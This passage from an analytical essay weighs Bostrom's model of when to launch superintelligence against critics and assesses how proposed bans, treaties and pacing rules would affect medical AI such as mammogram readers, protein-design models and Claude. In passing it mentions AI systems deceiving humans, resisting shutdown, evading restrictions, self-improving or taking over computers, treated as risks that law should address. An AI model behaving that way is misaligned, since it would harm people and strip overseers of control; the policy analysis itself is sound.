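His tables include one extreme case in which the death rate falls to its post-launch level as soon as superintelligence becomes available. In the scenario where it is available now and later safety research is slow, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the initial risk is 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years if it is 80%. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% lengthens them further, to 14.9 and 33.8 years. So in this version of the model, people who hardly ever died would still launch eventually, partly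 because they would be impatient for a better life.

### Why the old and sick should prefer an earlier date

The average of 40 years conceals large differences between people. Someone with less time left has a higher death rate, and the same formula then favours an earlier launch. This table again uses k = 0.10 and a starting risk of 50%:

| Average years left without superintelligence | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait |
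|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | None |
| 10 | 50% | About 4 weeks |
| 40 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 60 | 14% | 13 years |

In Bostrom's model, a terminally ill patient who cares only about their own lifespan should accept a 91% risk that a launch kills everyone, while a healthy young adult with the same priority should want to wait 13 years. No single launch date would suit both. Bostrom adds that people in poverty or misery also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain.

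Bostrom thinks the case for speed is stronger if society gives extra weight to people who are worse off. An opposing view holds that someone who has lived about 70 years has had a full life, so society should put the young first. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth extending mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which over two-thirds would give up at most a month of their next year of life to spend the rest of it in excellent health.

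People also care about others. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, so Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### What the 97% figure means

The paper's most quoted number, 97%, comes from its simple test, which shows that launching superintelligence would raise average life expectancy at any risk below that level. Bostrom told critics on the forum that the test does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models add considerations that often favour waiting.

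In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years would then pass the test, since 0.03 × 1,400 = 42, which is more than 40. Most people would find that monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that the outcome would be far more unequal. Both distinctions are reasonable, but they depend on values that an average lifespan cannot measure, which supports the critic's point.

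Another reader asked why everyone should expect a longer life. If only one person in a hundred received the new treatments and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after success would be about 54 years, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 25%.

The model also has no outcome worse than death. Several readers feared that a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's formulas give life after a successful launch a positive value, so they cannot represent that possibility.

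### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's case for speed reckless. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He also cares about future generations, whereas Bostrom's section on caring for others covers only people alive now.

Häggström's other complaint is that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. When a forum critic raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that a surgical patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer the demand for consent, because a developer who launches superintelligence, unlike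 a patient who chooses surgery, risks the lives of people who refused.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström suspects that this disclaimer lets him make a bold case for speed and then retreat to a modest claim when someone objects. On the forum, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper this way. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, introduced the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

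### Future generations

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for putting safety far ahead of speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, even on conservative assumptions. He still argued for prioritizing safety, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades uses up almost none of that time, while extinction loses all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

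The two papers are consistent. In 2003, Bostrom wrote that people who take a person-affecting view must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The 2026 model quantifies that trade-off. Bostrom chose to analyse the person-affecting view this time, but he said on the forum that he would not argue that it is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethical view.

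Even limited concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the waits for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to benefit future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

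Whether people have such concern is disputed. One critic noted that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change many decades ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on the present population and often leave debts to the next generation. But the recalculation shows that people can reject his short waits without valuing future generations as much as their own.

### Other ways to live longer

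Several readers objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. He shows what would happen if death rates fell, but most of his tables hold them constant until launch. Someone in their thirties might have a good chance of benefiting from new treatments in the next 40 years, and would then have less reason to gamble on superintelligence.

Another reader objected that superintelligence and no progress are not the only options, because people could use AI that is neither autonomous nor fully general to improve medicine and make better decisions about the remaining risks. The strongest medical evidence so far supports part of this objection, since most of it comes from specialised models and physics-based simulation. But those tools have not come close to halving death rates, the improvement that would add six years to the wait in Bostrom's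 model.

Bostrom agreed in the forum discussion that better medicine against ageing would be a good reason to launch later, but noted that progress has been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he sees this as another reason to pause as late as possible. If those advances need new frontier models, an early pause could delay the treatments that would make a longer wait less harmful.

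## What proposed pauses and bans would stop

In Bostrom's model, a pause is a single decision to wait. Real proposals are bills, treaties and company rules, and what patients would lose under each depends on which AI systems it covers and for how long. Four proposals, ranging from a permanent ban to a wait of a few weeks, are a bill in the US Congress, a proposed treaty, an open letter from employees of AI companies, and Dario Amodei's outline for legislation. None was law in December 2026.

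Three systems from the earlier cases can serve as tests of these proposals: Transpara, which scores mammograms; RFdiffusion, which designs proteins; and Claude, a frontier model that has run protein-design software on its own. A hospital or laboratory would want to know whether it could keep using the current version of each system and whether it would still get a better one.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

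Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban some systems and temporarily pause others.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to reach human level. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a test that is harder to meet, under which a system must beat people in most domains. The difference matters because frontier models already match experts at many tasks in mathematics and programming, but still do worse than radiologists on difficult scans.

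The ban also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, reports that the text lists six such traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

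Of these prohibitions, the ban on possession matters most for medicine because it could take away existing models, which a pause on training would leave in use. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies have already built. If courts agreed, biologists would lose the Claude models that designed protein binders, and hospitals would lose the language models that find errors in radiology reports.

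The sponsors may intend something milder. In their summary, the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could keep a model after making it safer. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke enthusiastically about possible "medical breakthroughs".

A protein-design model might have a listed trait too. RFdiffusion cannot do AI research or deceive anyone, but software that designs proteins to block a human target could also help someone design a toxin. The ban might cover RFdiffusion if a judge looked only at the list in the definition, but probably would not if the judge also required that the trait could lead to superintelligence.

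The penalties make such doubts more serious. They include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A university laboratory that was unsure about its protein model might stop using it to be safe.

According to Stan, the temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). It would begin at once and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so it has no fixed length. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

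The sponsors' summary lists no exemption for medicine, research or specialised models. Most medical software would not be covered because it is small and does only one thing. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected that "more capable AI systems could accelerate medical breakthroughs" (ITIF, 2026). His objection is about future frontier models, whose medical value is the least certain of all the benefits, and leaves out the existing models that the ban on possession might remove.

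The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), but President Trump opposes strict regulation of AI. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republican support.

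### A treaty against more powerful AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a much longer halt. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a treaty under which several countries would jointly monitor all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AI. They suggest setting the limit for unmonitored computing power as low as eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

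*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a similar plan in more detail, with the full text of an example agreement. Countries would introduce the restrictions in stages, locate and monitor existing AI chips, and delay superintelligence until people could develop it safely.

A hospital could keep using Transpara under such a treaty, because it scores one mammogram at a time and does not need a large group of chips. Researchers could also keep using RFdiffusion, because it can design a small protein in seconds. But to train much larger biological models, they would need a monitored site and the approval of its supervisors.

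In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that he might exempt from his proposed halt AI trained only to solve problems in biology, provided it did not learn from internet text and never reached the point of talking or planning. He added that he would drop the exemption if it complicated the halt at all. His conditions would allow a successor to AlphaFold but rule out a language model that reads papers and proposes drugs.

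Yudkowsky and Soares also want to make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods. This could affect medicine even with an exemption for biology, because specialised models such as RFdiffusion often use methods from general AI research. Biologists could keep using the methods they have, but might wait a long time for better ones.

### What a computing threshold would catch

Published figures show how far these limits are from the models biologists use. AlphaFold 2 trained for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's third-generation AI chip. Each chip has two cores and can perform at most 123 trillion operations a second, or 61.5 trillion per core:

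128 × 61.5 trillion × 11 days × 86,400 seconds a day = 7.5 × 10²¹ operations

The true number is lower, because chips rarely run at full speed. The American company EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train ESM3, a larger biological model for protein design from 2024. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model also from 2024. The leading companies seldom publish such figures for their newest models, which probably used more.

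The last column of this table shows roughly how long each model would take to train on eight chips, the limit that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, if each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second in practice.

| Model | Operations used in training | Share of the Act's threshold | Training time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | At most 7.5 × 10²¹ | Under 0.1% | Under a month |
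| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 11% | About 11 years |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | About 380 years |

The Act's pause would allow researchers to train the first two models but not the third. Under the treaty's limit, a university could still train another AlphaFold on its own chips, but training another ESM3 would require a monitored site.

The Act's threshold leaves less room for biological models than the table suggests, because the models are growing. ESM3 used at least 140 times as much computing as AlphaFold 2, which came out three years earlier. A successor that used ten times as much as ESM3 would cross the threshold, and the pause would cover it even if it could only design proteins. A threshold of 10²⁴, a tenth of the Act's, would already cover ESM3.

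Legislators could avoid this by adding a test of generality. A California statute, as published by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as one that was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on proteins would fall outside this definition at any size. But the test would not exempt a frontier model that a company had adapted to medicine, because the underlying model would still be general.

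A computing-power threshold is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. It would allow a small model that helps design viruses and block a large one that only reads scans. Its advantage is that inspectors can estimate computing power from the number of chips and how long they run, without judging what a model can do.

### Slowing down without a general pause

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request would not stop anyone from training or using a model. Its effect on medicine would depend on how governments later used the tools.

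Dario Amodei's November outline is more specific. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he wants a law based on five principles:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.
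- A "speed limit" would restrict the use of new models to build even better ones.
- Governments would be able to slow progress at the frontier, and to block training that was too risky.

The speed limit would be a waiting period, which Amodei proposes setting by law at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. Parekh adds that the company has delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

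The limit applies to one use of a model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's rule that for 14 days the company will not apply a new frontier model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". A biologist could use the same model for drug research on the first day, if the company's safeguards allowed it, and the rule would delay only the next model.

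Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants in law, would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

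These totals are also the longest that the waits could delay any medical benefit of the sixth model. The actual delay would be shorter, because human researchers and older models would keep working during each wait. A government could cause a longer delay if it used its power to block training.

Testing could affect medicine more directly than the waits do. In June, Amodei proposed mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The models best at biology are the most likely to fail the test for biological weapons. Their developers might then block questions about biology, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and drug researchers would lose access even without a pause.

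### The three systems under each proposal

| Proposal | Mammogram reader | Protein-design model | Frontier model used in drug research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act: permanent ban | Stays legal | Probably stays legal, unless courts decide that it helps to design weapons | Existing models could become illegal to possess |
| Act: temporary pause | Continues | Continues below 10²⁵ operations | No new models until the department is ready, then approval for each |
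| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Continues | Small models continue, large ones need a monitored site | No more powerful models, with no end date |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect, but makes later limits easier to enforce |
| Amodei's outline | No direct effect | No direct effect | Available to biologists after safety tests, with some delay to later models |

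No proposal would stop hospitals from using existing mammogram software or halt work on rentosertib and zasocitinib. The proposals differ mainly in their effects on frontier models, and only the Act's permanent ban might take away models that researchers already use.

AI tools for reading mammograms would also keep improving. Their developers need more scans, new comparisons with later diagnoses, and hospital trials, and none of the proposals restricts these.

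### Pausing only the AI that improves AI

Some supporters of a pause would pause only the development of AI that improves AI, along with closely related work such as designing AI chips. Companies could still develop AI for biology, chemistry and mathematics. These supporters argue that such a pause could even speed up medical research for a while.

These supporters reason that a model's abilities depend heavily on the data and practice tasks its developer pays for. The leading companies now spend a great deal on teaching models to write software and do AI research. If a law stopped this training, the companies could spend the money on biology instead. The supporters guess that putting a frontier model's entire training budget into biology could improve its biological abilities by a factor of 10 to 100. They accept that medicine would eventually fall behind where continued AI self-improvement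 would have taken it.

In Anthropic's protein experiment, a 48-hour session used up to 12,500 hours of processor time, or about 1.8 × 10²² operations at 400 trillion operations a second. A single training run of 10²⁶ operations uses as much computing as about 5,500 such sessions, so a pause that freed the chips from one run could supply thousands of laboratories.

Many biologists, though, already have more ideas than they can test, so a lack of computing power is often not what limits them. The factor of 10 to 100 is also only a guess. Specialised models have beaten general-purpose ones on mammograms but not on Radiology's Last Exam.

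A narrow pause would also need a different kind of law from the Act. Training a biological model on a frontier model's budget would take more than 10²⁵ operations, so the Act would pause the project that is supposed to make up for the loss.

Supporters of a narrow pause admit that it would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would have to check the data and practice tasks used in every large training run to tell a biology model from one that improves AI. Companies would argue about borderline cases. For example, they might claim, perhaps correctly, that training a model in AI research also makes it better at biology. Amodei's evaluators could see the training data and tasks from inside a company, but not in a country that refused to admit them.

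Companies would have less reason to cheat on a narrow halt than on a complete one, because they could still sell AI for all the uses it didn't cover. A complete halt threatens the survival of a business that sells frontier models.

### Chips and data centres

A pause could also affect medicine by changing how much computing power is available. Stopping large training runs would free existing chips for other uses, but stopping data centre construction would leave less computing power available. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the building of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

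Existing data centres could stay open under that bill, but hospitals, drug companies and chatbot users would have to share a supply of computing power that no longer grew. The bill does not distinguish between data centres that train frontier models and those that store scans or simulate drug molecules. A company like Schrödinger, whose simulations need a lot of computing power, might therefore pay more for it, although the Act's pause would not apply to its software.

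The surplus of freed chips might not last either. Companies buy AI chips largely because they expect more powerful models to earn money. If a long pause made that unlikely, they would order fewer chips, and chipmakers would have less reason to develop better ones. Biologists could have plenty of cheap computing power in the first years of a pause but, ten years later, have less than they would have had without it.

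### Whether useful abilities are also dangerous ones

Exemptions for specialised models would preserve most of AI's medical benefits only if most of those benefits will come from specialised models. Some people who want faster AI development think they won't. They expect AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many kinds of jobs.

They argue that a treatment depends on many industries. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners also depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. Similarly, a better model for biology would not be enough to cure cancer or reverse ageing. Somebody also has to manufacture the drug, run the trial and deliver the treatment, and an agent that can do many jobs could help with all of this.

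They add that the same abilities make these agents both useful and dangerous. An agent that can plan a long project, use other software and work without supervision could speed up a drug programme or help to take over a company's computers. On this view, a law that removed the danger would also remove most of the benefit, and an exemption for AlphaFold would preserve little of that benefit.

The history of drug development supports the first half of the argument. Human trials and approval take up most of rentosertib's schedule, and protein models cannot recruit patients or inspect factories. But general-purpose agents have not yet been shown to shorten those steps.

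Usefulness and danger are inseparable in some AI abilities but not in all. Drug design and weapon design overlap, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. The skills Claude used to run protein-design software are also close to those it would need to run experiments on AI models. But deceiving people and resisting shutdown do not help anyone find a drug, and removing these tendencies would make a model more useful to a laboratory.

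A rule can restrict what a model is used for, even when the same ability serves both AI research and biology. Anthropic's waiting period, for example, bars the use of a new model for AI research but not for biology. Such a rule depends on people following it and on evaluators being able to catch those who don't. It offers no protection against a model that acts on its own, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares would rather prevent anyone from building such a model.

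Researchers could measure part of the overlap by training a frontier model to be poor at AI research, then giving it and the original the same protein design tasks and comparing how many designs bind. If the results were similar, the Act's department could require companies to remove the ability to do AI research without much harm to biology. If the altered model did much worse, an exemption for medicine would have to allow that dangerous ability too.
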